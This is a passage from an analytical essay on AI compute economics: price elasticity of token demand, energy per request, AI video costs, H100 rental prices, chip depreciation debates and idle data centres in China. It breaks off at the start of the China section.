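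This is weaker support for Cuban than it seems. Expensive models are usually better, so comparing models can make buyers look indifferent to price when they are paying for quality. Testing Cuban's warning requires knowing how use changes when the same quality gets cheaper. The traffic can also make total demand look more responsive to price than it is, because a model that cuts its price may take customers from its rivals without adding to total use.

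Growth figures do not settle the question either. Tokens on Amazon's Bedrock grew nearly seventeenfold in a year. If prices for the same quality fell tenfold over that time and explain all the growth, *n* is about 1.2. If use would have doubled without the price cuts, *n* is about 0.9. The same growth is therefore consistent with *n* above or below 1, depending on *G*, which nobody can observe. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) attributes an "explosion of demand" to DeepSeek's low prices, but use was already growing quickly before DeepSeek, and the paper does not separate the effect of lower prices from that existing growth.

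*n* could plausibly exceed 1. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that each task has a price above which it isn't worth doing with AI, so a price cut makes more tasks worth paying for. Many of these are jobs for agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Agents can keep using tokens overnight, whereas chatbot use is limited by how many answers people can read in a day.

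*Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026) describes a research project from November 2026 whose AI agents used 75.1 billion tokens of DeepSeek's V4 models. At list prices this cost about $3,300, or around 4 cents per million tokens. The average was so low partly because 98 per cent of the tokens were cached, meaning that DeepSeek could reuse results from text it had already processed. At GPT-4's March 2023 price of about $37.50 per million, the same number of tokens would have cost $2.8 million, and presumably nobody would have run the project that way.

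*Hyperscalers could end up resembling airlines* (Ma, 2026) reports that some people were giving Microsoft's Copilot Cowork agent hundreds of tasks a week, and quotes an executive as saying that "the costs can go very high". Users weren't paying for each task, but Microsoft was moving the product to usage-based pricing and considering DeepSeek as a cheaper model for it. The heavy use suggests that demand for AI is large when an extra task costs the user nothing, but it is less clear how much of that demand would remain once users pay for what they use.

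Ma was reporting an argument by Gary Marcus, a psychologist and longtime critic of the AI boom. He thinks more efficient rivals could displace models that depend on huge numbers of expensive chips, and that price wars will leave the hyperscalers with margins like those of airlines. Cheap open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make this more plausible. They could hurt a company such as OpenAI without leaving any data centres unused, because they run on the same kinds of chips.

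### Better software and better chips

Cuban did not say whether he expected the breakthroughs in software or in hardware, but they would have different effects on the buildings.

DeepSeek's savings were mostly in software. Owners can apply such methods to chips that are already running, so that each chip handles more requests at once. If demand does not rise in response, both chips and buildings have spare capacity within weeks, even if no one has bought new equipment. Fibre had no close equivalent, because a cable's owner had to buy new lasers and amplifiers to increase its capacity.

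A better chip takes longer to have an effect, because factories have to make it and data centre owners have to buy it. Once it is widely available, the old chips cost too much to run for the work they do, and their owners lose money. But the building and its grid connection keep their value if the owner can refit them for the new chips. Hardware gains are therefore more dangerous to a neocloud that borrowed to buy chips than to a landlord with a large power supply.

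Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to separate the two. They calculated the cost of running AI models on standard tests between April 2024 and October 2025, using the lowest available token prices and the number of tokens each model needed. For the best-value models, the price of a given score fell five- to tenfold a year. They then looked only at open-weight models, which should have small markups because many firms can offer them, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. They attributed the remaining gain, about threefold a year, to better algorithms. If this is right, software improvements alone could triple the output of installed chips every year, provided people are content with the same level of ability.

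The same paper found that the total cost of running the tests stayed flat or rose, because developers kept releasing larger models that reasoned for longer. Customers who want the best model available may therefore use as much computing as before, or more, and get better answers.

### How fast the price is falling

Published estimates of how fast AI prices are falling vary widely, largely because researchers measure different things. The research group Epoch AI took the scores of well-known models on six tests and tracked the price of the cheapest model that could match each score. The price per token fell between ninefold and 900-fold a year, depending on the score. The price of matching GPT-4's March 2023 score of 33 per cent on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. By December 2024 Phi 4, a small Microsoft model, scored 53 per cent on the same questions at 12 cents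 per million tokens, about 300 times cheaper than GPT-4 had been.

Epoch AI, whose data end in early 2025, warned that the fastest price declines were recent and might not last. Gundlach and colleagues found lower rates of decline, partly because they counted all the tokens a model needed to finish a test. A reasoning model with a low price per token can still be expensive to use if it needs many tokens. They also found that prices fell unevenly, by about 31-fold a year for the highest-scoring models on science questions and 1.7-fold for the lowest-scoring ones.

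Prices for current models have fallen much more slowly. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that prices halved every 1.1 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones. Flagship prices showed no clear trend, because reasoning models cost on average 31.5 times as much as others. A company that always buys the best model has therefore seen hardly any of the price cuts that are supposed to make it use more AI.

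### Energy per request

The need for a data centre depends on how much power AI uses, and there is much less evidence on energy than on price. In August 2025 Google reported that a typical text request to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, about what a microwave oven uses in a second. It said the figure had fallen 33-fold in 12 months, mostly through improvements to its models and software. At that rate, Google would need less power for these requests each year unless their number grew more than 33-fold.

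But Google's figure was for the median text request, so it gives little idea of how much energy the longest ones use. *Photons = Tokens* estimates that a model uses 0.0001 to 0.002 watt-hours for each token it writes. At 0.0005, the value the paper uses in its own calculations, 0.24 watt-hours is enough for about 480 tokens, an ordinary chat answer. A reasoning model that writes 10,000 tokens would use 5 watt-hours, about 20 times as much, which would offset most of a 33-fold gain. An agent may write far more, and video, which Cuban named as the use that could prove him wrong, also needs much more computing than text.

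The improvement looks slower over a longer period. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study by Saad-Falcon and others, who found that models became 3.1 times as energy-efficient on the same hardware between 2023 and 2025, or less than twofold a year. If work per watt improves this slowly while prices fall five- or tenfold, data centres tend to fill up under the formula.

### The acceleration in 2026

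Most of these estimates are too early to reflect what has happened in 2026. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). During pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. Two days later, Cotra and Denain (2026), writing for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed the figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. Since February 2026 it had been falling by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

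A lower loss does not mean that a model uses less power, so this is not necessarily the breakthrough Cuban was waiting for. A developer can lower loss by finding better methods or by using more chips, and only better methods count as efficiency. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research in a few increasingly large training runs. If gw is right, part of the acceleration came from using more computing power and part was a one-off catch-up.

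The data are also limited because they cover only pretraining, as Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, but GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, was far more capable because of the training that followed pretraining. He also reported that the philosopher Toby Ord suspected the shape of the curve was a measurement error, though Mowshowitz doubted this.

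Patel and Han (2026) measured training efficiency more directly in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They trained small models using the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025, and compared how much computing it took to reach the same ability. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, training became about 44 times as efficient in six years, or nearly twice as efficient each year. Their models were tiny by 2026 standards, so the rate for the largest models could be quite different.

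Even if OpenAI's acceleration is entirely due to better methods, the company still has to choose how to use it. It could make smaller models that match today's while using a fraction of the power, which would raise *k* and help to empty data centres. Or it could keep its models large and sell them for work that no AI could do before, which would raise *G* and help to fill data centres.

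## AI video, the use Cuban said could prove him wrong

Cuban told Calacanis in July that if he turned out to be wrong about data centres, it would be because of video. The two linked this to robotics and to world models, systems that learn to predict how a physical scene will unfold, such as where a dropped cup will land. Developers train many of these models on video. Cuban has money in both AI video, through Synthesia, and world models, through Yann LeCun's company.

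Video is a sensible exception because making one short clip can take as much electricity as answering 2,000 text requests. A fairly small number of users could therefore keep many chips in use.

### Why a clip takes so much computing

A chat model writes its answer one token at a time. Most video models instead use diffusion, which starts with random noise the size of the whole clip and removes a little of it at each of about 50 steps until a video is left. The model has to process the entire clip at every step. Many models do this twice per step, once with the user's description and once without, because exaggerating the difference between the two outputs makes the video match the description better.

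Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni (2025), in *Video Killed the Energy Budget*, worked out what this costs for Wan 2.1, an open model from Alibaba, on an Nvidia H100 chip. Wan compresses the clip and divides it into tokens, which here are small patches of picture spanning a few frames. For a clip of *T* frames, each *H* pixels high and *W* pixels wide,

number of tokens = (1 + *T*/4) × *H*/16 × *W*/16

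The standard clip has 81 frames of 720 by 1,280 pixels and lasts a little over five seconds, which comes to about 76,500 tokens. The model compares every token with every other so that a ball leaving one patch appears in the next. This takes nearly 6 billion comparisons in each of the model's 32 layers, at every step. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of tokens, so a clip twice as long needs roughly four times as much computing for this part, and doubling both the height and the width multiplies it by about 16.

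The smaller version of Wan needs around 180 quadrillion calculations for its standard clip, according to these formulas. An H100 running at 46 per cent of its peak speed would take 406 seconds, and the researchers measured 410. They fitted the 46 per cent figure to their own measurements, which helps explain the close match, but the formula also worked well when they varied the clip's length and resolution.

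### How many clips would fill a gigawatt

For text, the best comparison is Google's figure of 0.24 watt-hours for a typical Gemini request. According to *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025), it includes idle machines and the data centre's overheads, such as cooling. Delavande and colleagues measured only the computer making the clip, so the table adds 20 per cent to their figures before comparing them with Google's. It also assumes that

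- the site draws a full gigawatt day and night, or 24 gigawatt-hours a day, of which 20 reach the computers;
- the chips do nothing else, and are as efficient as the H100 in the test.

| Request | Energy measured | Energy with overheads, as a multiple of the text request | Requests a day to use one gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini text request | 0.24 Wh | 1 | 100 billion |
| LTX-Video, 5 seconds, 512 × 704 pixels | 3.7 Wh | 18 | 5.4 billion |
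| CogVideoX-5B, 6 seconds, 480 × 720 | 25 Wh | 130 | 790 million |
| Wan 2.1, small version, 5 seconds, 720 × 1,280 | 90 Wh | 450 | 220 million |
| Wan 2.1, large version, 5 seconds, 720 × 1,280 | 415 Wh | 2,100 | 48 million |

The LTX figure is probably too high. That model took 9.7 seconds per clip, and an H100 running at its 700-watt limit for that long uses less than 2 watt-hours.

A model has to make a clip only once, however many people watch it, so 48 million clips a day could serve many of the billions of people who watch short videos on their phones. Showing viewers AI videos from a shared pool would need far less computing than making new ones for each viewer.

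Delavande and colleagues also tested the models as their developers had published them, without the shortcuts a commercial service would use. *Adaptive Spectral Feature Forecasting for Diffusion Sampling Acceleration* (2026) describes one such shortcut, which runs the full network at only some of the steps and forecasts its output at the others. This made video generation up to 4.67 times faster with almost no loss in quality scores. If energy fell by the same factor, it would take about 225 million clips a day from the large version of Wan to use a gigawatt, instead of 48 million. Newer chips are also faster. *Measured from the feed* (2026), which models the computing needed for AI video on social media, treats Nvidia's B200 as about 2.27 times as fast as an H100, though the B200 also draws more power.

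Prices suggest that commercial services have gone much further. In October 2026 the Chinese developer Shengshu launched its Vidu Q4 model at prices from 0.09 yuan a second, according to TMTPost's *价格从“元”降到“分”，AI视频的下半场开打了* (2026). Five seconds would cost about 6 US cents, which would pay for less than two minutes on a GPU at $2 an hour, the rent DeepSeek assumed in its own accounts. The large version of Wan needed 31 minutes. That gap is very wide, although the lowest price presumably buys a low resolution and Shengshu may be selling at a loss.

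So the breakthroughs Cuban expects apply to video too. Video can prove him wrong only if people respond to cheaper clips by making many more of them, or longer and sharper ones. There is some sign that clips are getting longer and sharper. Kling 4.0, which the Chinese company Kuaishou began testing in September, makes 30-second clips in 4K. By Wan's formula, such a clip would need around 2,000 times as much computing as the standard five-second one. No one could sell that at a normal price, so Kuaishou must have found ways to avoid most of the cost.

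### Sora's launch and closure

OpenAI ran the most public trial of AI video. It showed its first Sora model in February 2024 and released a second, which added speech and sound effects, on 30 September 2025. The second model came in an app that let people put themselves into short clips and share them. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) presented the model as a step towards AI that understands the physical world. The app topped Apple's app chart and reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had.

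Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that Sora downloads had fallen 45 per cent by January. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day*, summarising a Wall Street Journal investigation, said that users peaked at about a million, dropped to around 500,000 and never recovered. On 24 March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close Sora. The app shut on 26 April, and the service for outside developers was to follow in September. Disney had agreed to license more than 200 characters to OpenAI and invest $1 billion in the company, but the deal collapsed before any money changed hands.

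OpenAI dropped Sora partly because it had brought complaints about deepfakes and copyright, which were awkward for a company thinking of going public. But the main reason seems to have been that OpenAI was short of chips and had a better use for them. Anthropic was winning business customers with its coding tools, and OpenAI's head of applications, Fidji Simo, told staff to drop "side quests" and concentrate on coding and business users, according to Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026). Before the announcement, OpenAI had reportedly moved Sora's chips to a new model for coding and office work, code-named Spud. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* adds that the Sora team had proposed a new model to make videos inside ChatGPT, but the company turned it down because of the cost of training. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he loved Sora but "we need to concentrate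 our compute" on automated researchers and companies, as quoted in Boing Boing's *OpenAI pulls plug on Sora after realizing it built a money incinerator*.

Sora was expensive for an app with half a million users, but it used little power compared with a large data centre. If the whole million dollars a day went on chips at $2 an hour each, it paid for about 21,000 chips running all day. Based on the figures above, an H100 with its share of the server and cooling draws roughly a kilowatt, so Sora would have used about 21 megawatts, or 2 per cent of a gigawatt. The real figure could be a few times higher, since some accounts describe the million as a loss after revenue and OpenAI may pay less than $2 an hour per chip.

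OpenAI may not have given up on video. In October 2026, The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reported that the company planned to bring Sora back, and that xAI and Google had continued with video in the meantime.

### Kling and the Chinese micro-dramas

AI video has done much better in China. Kling passed 100 million users in early June 2026, up from 60 million at the end of 2025, according to Xinhua's *融资密集落地 AI视频大模型竞速商业化* (2026). In March it was earning at a rate of nearly $500 million a year, about five times as much as a year before. Investors put almost $3 billion into it over the summer, at a valuation of up to $18 billion. The same article lists expensive computing and users who soon leave as problems for the whole industry, so they were not unique to Sora.

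The clearest commercial success is the micro-drama, a serial in very short episodes that people watch on their phones. About 122,000 of the roughly 128,000 released in the first quarter of 2026 used AI, according to 虎嗅网's *AI视频产品PixVerse快速崛起始末* (2026). A technology chief at one Chinese producer, quoted by Xinhua, estimated that AI has cut the cost of making one from 300,000–500,000 yuan to 30,000–50,000.

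These figures give a rough upper limit on the computing involved. At 40,000 yuan each, the 122,000 dramas cost about $700 million to make. If the producers had spent all of that on renting chips at $2 an hour each, with nothing for writers or editors, they could have kept about 160,000 chips running for the quarter, drawing about 160 megawatts. That is at most about a sixth of a one-gigawatt data centre, even though AI has already taken over almost all of this market. Kling's entire revenue, spent the same way, would pay for about 29 megawatts. Keeping a full gigawatt of such chips running for a year would cost around $17.5 billion.

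Cheaper chips would raise these limits, and Kling's revenue is growing fast, but most people who try AI video pay very little for it. PixVerse, another Chinese service, had nearly 100 million users at the end of 2025 and annualized revenue of $40 million, or about 40 cents per user. Xie Xuzhang, a co-founder of the company behind PixVerse, expects video to become the largest consumer of tokens in AI, though he has an obvious interest in saying so.

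### World models and robots

World models could use much more computing than making clips does, because they may have to run continuously. A robot might use a world model to predict the results of several movements before choosing one, and a developer might use one to create thousands of artificial kitchens to train the robot in. LTX-Video, the fastest model in the table, took 9.7 seconds on one H100 to make five seconds of video, so it would need about two chips to generate video in real time. At that rate, half a million continuous streams would use a gigawatt. Large robot fleets, or games that a model generates as people play, could require that many streams.

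Some of that work would happen outside data centres. A robot cannot wait long for a response from a distant server, so its maker may prefer to run a smaller model on a chip inside the robot. Developers would still train models in data centres, but they do this in bursts.

In late 2026 companies are investing heavily in world models, but there is little sign that people use them much. OpenAI kept its Sora researchers and moved them to simulating the world for robotics. Shengshu, which also describes itself as a world-model company, raised $500 million in July. Fang Han, who runs the Chinese technology company Kunlun, told Xinhua that world models would become basic infrastructure for games and film in three to five years. If he is right, the demand will arrive between 2029 and 2031, late in the lives of many of today's chips.

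### Agents that write code and do office work

Coding and office agents are very probably adding more demand than video, though the large companies don't publish how they divide their chips between the two. The best evidence is OpenAI's decision to move chips from video to Spud. In the Milken Institute's *Manias, Panics, and Crashes*, the financial historian Sebastian Mallaby said that coding had produced the first truly great AI assistant, and that much of the rest was impressive but not yet worth a lot of money to anyone.

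An agent that wrote a million tokens a day would use 500 watt-hours daily, at the earlier estimate of 0.0005 watt-hours per token of text. Generating one five-second clip with the large version of Wan takes the same amount, including overheads. About 48 million such agents, or the same number of clips a day, would therefore use a gigawatt. But an employer may be glad to pay for an agent every working day, while half of Sora's users lost interest within months.

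Agents also get more out of each chip than video models do. 雷峰网's *Sora 为什么输给 Codex？* (2026), which compared Sora with OpenAI's coding agent, argued that how fast a product can expand now depends on whether its GPU time can be reused. Agents can reuse a lot, as the cached tokens in the virtual cell project showed, whereas a video model starts each new clip from fresh noise.

Agents have begun to take over some video work. DoNews's *AI视频生成没有「终局」* (2026) describes people asking Claude Opus 5.5, a general model, for a promotional film. The model writes code for the animation, finds the material and adds a voice. One such film cost $2. To change a shot, the user has the model edit a few lines of code instead of generating the clip again. This method suits charts and advertisements better than drama, but some demand for video will therefore reach data centres as demand for text generation.

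Cuban could therefore be wrong about empty data centres for a reason he did not name. OpenAI's closure of Sora doesn't rule out AI video, the reason he did name, because it came during a shortage, when any chip used for video was unavailable for writing code. In a glut, companies would not have to choose between the two. Owners would rent idle chips cheaply to anyone, and video makers would be obvious customers because they need a lot of computing and can't pay much for it. They might keep many of the buildings in use without paying enough to cover the owners' debts.

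## The rental price of the Nvidia H100 chip

If companies had more computing power than they could use, owners of idle chips would have to cut their rents to find customers. Rents on older chips should fall first, because those chips do less work for the same electricity and customers would switch to newer ones once there were enough. The Nvidia H100 is a good chip to watch. Nvidia released it in September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT, and it became the standard chip for training and running large AI models. It belongs to the Hopper generation, along with the H200, which has more memory. The next generation, Blackwell, includes the much faster B200 and B300.

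The H100 has no single rental price, because customers can rent one for an hour or for several years, and most negotiate in private. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that also helps AI developers find chips to rent, tracks prices in two ways. Its composite index averages prices from clouds and marketplaces, with the most weight on hyperscalers. Its one-year contract series comes from a monthly survey of more than 100 buyers, sellers and providers, and gives the range of the middle half of prices. The table shows both, in dollars per chip per hour, from SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*.

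| Period | Composite index | One-year contract |
|---|---|---|
| January–June 2023 | – | $2.70–3.40 |
| July–December 2023 | $6.62 | $2.65–3.30 |
| April–June 2024 | $4.77 | $2.20–2.50 |
| October–December 2024 | $3.91 | $1.90–2.10 |
| April–June 2025 | $3.34 | $1.80–2.10 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | $2.82 | $1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | $2.00–2.70 |
| April 2026 | – | $2.10–2.70 |

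### Why rents fell and then rose

In 2023 AI developers wanted far more H100s than Nvidia could make. Production then caught up, and neoclouds bought the chips in large numbers. Until late 2025, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, owners had many spare chips and competed on price to keep them in use before newer ones arrived. Most people in the industry expected rents to keep falling. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, joked that once Blackwell was shipping in volume "you couldn't give Hoppers away" (DSHR's Blog, 2026). By October 2025 the midpoint of the range for one-year contracts was $1.70 an hour, 44 per cent less than in early 2023.

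The contract price then rose almost 40 per cent in five months, to $2.35 in March 2026. SemiAnalysis attributed the rise mainly to agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code. It also named image and video models as a major source of demand early in the year, which gives some support to the exception Cuban made for video.

Limited supply also pushed up rental prices. AI servers need a lot of memory, and contract prices for one common type were on course to reach about five times their level of a year earlier. Server makers raised prices by more than the extra cost, so some operators delayed or abandoned new projects. Companies that already owned H100 servers could charge more to rent them out. By March, half the providers that SemiAnalysis asked for a modest cluster of 64 Hopper chips had none left. Some customers renewed H100 contracts at the same rate they had agreed two or three years earlier,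 and others divided up their clusters and sublet them.

The composite index hardly moved during this period, probably because it includes many posted prices for short rentals, which providers change only occasionally. On-demand H100s had sold out by February 2026, so customers could no longer easily rent one at the posted price. The contract series reflects the shortage better.

SemiAnalysis sells its data and arranges some of these deals, so a second source is useful. Silicon Data (2025) launched a daily index of H100 rents. According to AI CERTs, these rents averaged $2.36 an hour in June 2025, down from $3.06 some months earlier. In theCUBE's *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange*, Silicon Data's chief executive said that on-demand rents at neoclouds had risen 15–20 per cent since January 2026 for both the H100 and its 2020 predecessor, the A100.

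Later figures come from other indexes and do not continue the series in the table. 정's *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (2026) reported that an H100 cost $3.28 an hour on the trading platform Ornn on 7 September, up 22 per cent in a month. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) put an index of completed rentals at $2.74 in mid-October and the median advertised price at $3.53. The latest figure, $2.95 for 28 November, comes from an unnamed index cited in EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The gap between advertised and completed rental prices is larger than most of the monthly changes, so small changes mean little. But none of these measures shows the steep fall that a surplus of old chips should cause.

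### The price cuts of November 2026

Signs of a surplus have appeared among the newest chips. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described "a sudden overhang of supply". Rents on multi-year contracts for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips fell 30–40 per cent in a few weeks, according to 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026), which relayed The Information's reporting. Elon Musk's SpaceX, which rents out AI chips, cut the price of small Blackwell clusters from about $15 an hour per chip to $10–12. Musk confirmed the cut but said prices were still rising for the large clusters used in training.

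Citing press reports, Michael Parekh (2026) wrote in *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* that Anthropic would not renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s. SpaceX offered them to new tenants at about $5 an hour, 23 per cent below the market rate. This is closer to the kind of evidence that would support Cuban's forecast, since the H200 is an older chip and Anthropic is one of the largest customers.

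The price fell because supply rose and demand weakened, not because of a breakthrough in efficiency. New American rules stopped Chinese companies from using advanced chips in data centres abroad, which freed some of those chips for others. Higher borrowing costs and delays in building data centres also reduced AI companies' demand for chips. The head of one neocloud, quoted in *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (Сизов, 2026), guessed that the rules might free about a gigawatt of computing, which he thought too little to cause a large glut.

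Two of the index firms told the same publication that they had seen at most a one-off dip. On Ornn, a B200 cost $8.92 an hour in early December, below its November peak but still 40 per cent more than three months earlier. Short-term rents can stay high while long-term ones fall if customers urgently need chips now but expect lower prices later. That would fit the reports of both shortage and surplus.

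Long contracts were already much cheaper per hour before the cuts. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculated in *Adding It Up* that CoreWeave's contracts of three to six months earned about $40 million a year per megawatt, while five-year contracts at several companies earned $9.7–18.7 million. Part of the gap arises because companies signed some of the long contracts when rents were lower. Even so, an owner cannot count on today's hourly price for five years. Ornn's estimate that a B200 earns back its purchase price in about nine months depends on that price.

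Investors disagree about where rental prices will go. Michael Burry, famous for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, wrote that if the reports were right, the fall in prices had only just begun. Leopold Aschenbrenner, an investor with a large stake in Anthropic, expects chips to rent for hundreds of dollars an hour, because he thinks AI will speed up its own development and put the chips to increasingly valuable use.

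### Three years or six

A year earlier, in November 2025, Burry had accused the hyperscalers of inflating their profits by spreading the cost of chips over too many years. He argued that Nvidia's products were on a cycle of two or three years, so the companies should not have assumed longer useful lives. He estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, and that by 2028 Oracle would be overstating its profits by about 27 per cent and Meta by about 21 per cent.

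Nvidia replied in a memo to analysts that its customers wrote off GPUs over four to six years because the chips lasted that long, and that A100s from 2020 were still heavily used. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, said that when a contract for a batch of H100s ended, a customer rented them again at 95 per cent of the original price. Burry answered that a chip could be fully booked and still not be worth much. In early 2025 Meta had lengthened the estimated life of most of its servers to five and a half years, while Amazon had shortened its estimate for some servers from six years to five because AI was developing so quickly.

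According to Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026), a new H100 without a server still cost $25,000–35,000 in July 2026. Suppose a company buys one for $30,000 and earns $10,000 a year from it after running costs.

| | Written off over three years | Written off over six years |
|---|---|---|
| Depreciation per year | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| Profit per year, years 1–3 | $0 | $5,000 |
| Value in the accounts after year 3 | $0 | $15,000 |
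| Profit per year, years 4–6, if the chip keeps earning | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| Write-off in year 4, if the chip is worthless | none | $15,000 |

The company receives the same cash in both columns, and only the timing of its reported profit differs. The total profit is $30,000 if the chip lasts six years and zero if it lasts three. The timing matters a lot to a company whose purchases are growing fast, because most of its chips are less than three years old, which is when the longer schedule makes profits look better. If the chips turn out to last three years, shareholders will have paid for profits the company never made.

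Rents favour the companies so far. The first H100s are now four years old and still rent for nearly $3 an hour. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H100 SXM* puts the cost of an H100 at $1.17 an hour for a hyperscaler and $1.55 for a neocloud. Including its share of the other equipment, the chip draws 1.37 kilowatts, which costs about 14 cents an hour at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour. Once an owner has paid for the chip, renting it out is worthwhile at any price above the cost of running it. Even allowing for space, repairs and staff, rents could probably fall by more than half before owners had reason to switch an H100 off. In a glut, owners would therefore lose money well before they shut down their data centres.

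A useful life of three years was too short an estimate for the first H100s. Six years remains unproven, because the oldest will not reach that age until late 2028, and most are newer. Some customers have renewed contracts that run through 2028, which is encouraging for the companies. But Burry's estimate mostly concerns newer chips, including many that the hyperscalers had not yet bought when he made it. A B300 bought at the height of a shortage could lose value faster than the H100 did.

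A shortage of power could also shorten the H100's useful life. A B200 is rated at about 1,000 watts, compared with 700 for an H100, but it rented for $9.52 an hour on 28 November and earned more than twice as much per watt. An owner with a full building and no spare electricity would want to replace H100s with B200s even if the H100s were still making money. This would hurt the accounts of a company that had planned to use its H100s for six years, but the building would stay in use.

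Resale prices would be better evidence than rents, because a buyer of a used chip has to judge what it will earn over the rest of its life. There was little market for used H100s until recently. *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (SiliconANGLE, July 2026) reported that one had opened.

### New capacity, orders and revenue

Rents rose while the supply of computing power was growing very quickly, and they would have fallen sharply if demand had not grown too. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024, or grown 2.5-fold a year. In November it estimated that the total capacity for running agents, across all AI chips sold so far, had grown 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, largely because newer chips are much better at this work.

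The hyperscalers' customers have also signed contracts for years ahead. Around the end of 2025, Microsoft reported $625 billion of commercial contracts for services it had not yet delivered. Oracle reported $523 billion, Amazon's cloud business $244 billion and Google's $240 billion. The four companies' contracts totalled about $1.6 trillion. In October 2026, Microsoft and Amazon said they could not add capacity fast enough. Together, the contracts and these statements are good evidence that the largest builders have customers waiting. The newsletter ARPU argued that there was no glut, noting that Amazon had raised the price of reserving its most powerful Nvidia machines by 20 per cent.

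But a few customers account for much of the backlog. OpenAI made up about 45 per cent of Microsoft's total and had reportedly agreed to spend $300 billion with Oracle. Together, these commitments are more than a third of the $1.6 trillion. *Don't Look Up*, by the industry critic Ed Zitron on Where's Your Ed At, cites bank analysts' estimates that two customers, evidently OpenAI and Anthropic, will spend $197 billion on the three largest clouds in 2027. The cloud companies will receive this money only if their customers can pay.

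OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November 2026, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to The Wall Street Journal, though OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. SemiAnalysis reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue grew from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $25 billion within about a quarter. If customers are moving from OpenAI to Anthropic, total demand for chips need not fall, because Anthropic rents them too.

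A slowdown in total customer spending would be more serious. Phillips (2026) reported in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that token prices had plunged during 2026, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic were in a price war. Usage surged, but growth in spending slowed sharply. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, said the businesses that used AI most were slowing their spending fastest. This suggests that, at least in the short run, the price elasticity of demand is not much above 1 and may be below it. The fall in prices is not yet evidence that AI needs less power, because the price war caused part of it.

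Developers are paying higher rents for chips and charging less for what the chips produce. More efficient models can make up some of the difference, and growth in use can help if developers still profit on each token. Gradient Flow's *AI Can Win While Data Centers Lose* cites AI use growing seven- to twentyfold a year and revenue growing only three- or fourfold. Such revenue growth would be extraordinary in any other industry, but the companies built data centres in expectation of faster growth.

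### What holds rents up

Investors are paying for a large part of the demand. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI reportedly had revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, so its customers covered slightly less than half of its costs of about $21 billion. If investors stopped covering the rest, OpenAI would have to cut back, and H100 rental prices could fall even if people used its products as much as before.

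Some renters may also be holding more chips than they need. During the shortage early in the year, customers renting H100s on demand refused to give them up because they might not get them back. This made sense for each customer, but it worsened the shortage and made demand look stronger. Such hoarding can reverse quickly. In December 2026 brokers said some AI start-ups were quietly trying to rent out servers, according to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*.

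JPMorgan estimated in June that shipments of new AI chips would rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027. The memory shortage has delayed some projects, so rents could drop when it eases and the delayed servers arrive with the new ones. Software efficiency gains like DeepSeek's could add to the surplus within weeks.

A lack of grid power can let the owners of chips that are already running charge high rents for longer, even while other data centres sit unused, because chips in a warehouse or in a finished building with no electricity do not relieve a shortage.

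## Data centres already standing idle in China and California

Some finished data centres already stand unused. In China, many that opened during a rush in 2023 and 2024 could not find enough customers, while two in Santa Clara, California, could not get enough electricity. China is the closer match to Cuban's warning, which was about a lack of customers. However, a breakthrough in efficiency was not the main reason China's data centres stood empty.

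### China's building rush

Chinese companies began stockpiling AI chips in the spring of 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4. According to Sixth Tone's *Can China’s Unused Data Centers Get a Second Life?*, developers announced more than 500 data centre projects at the height of the boom, from late 2023 to early 2024. By early 2025 more than 150 were operating.

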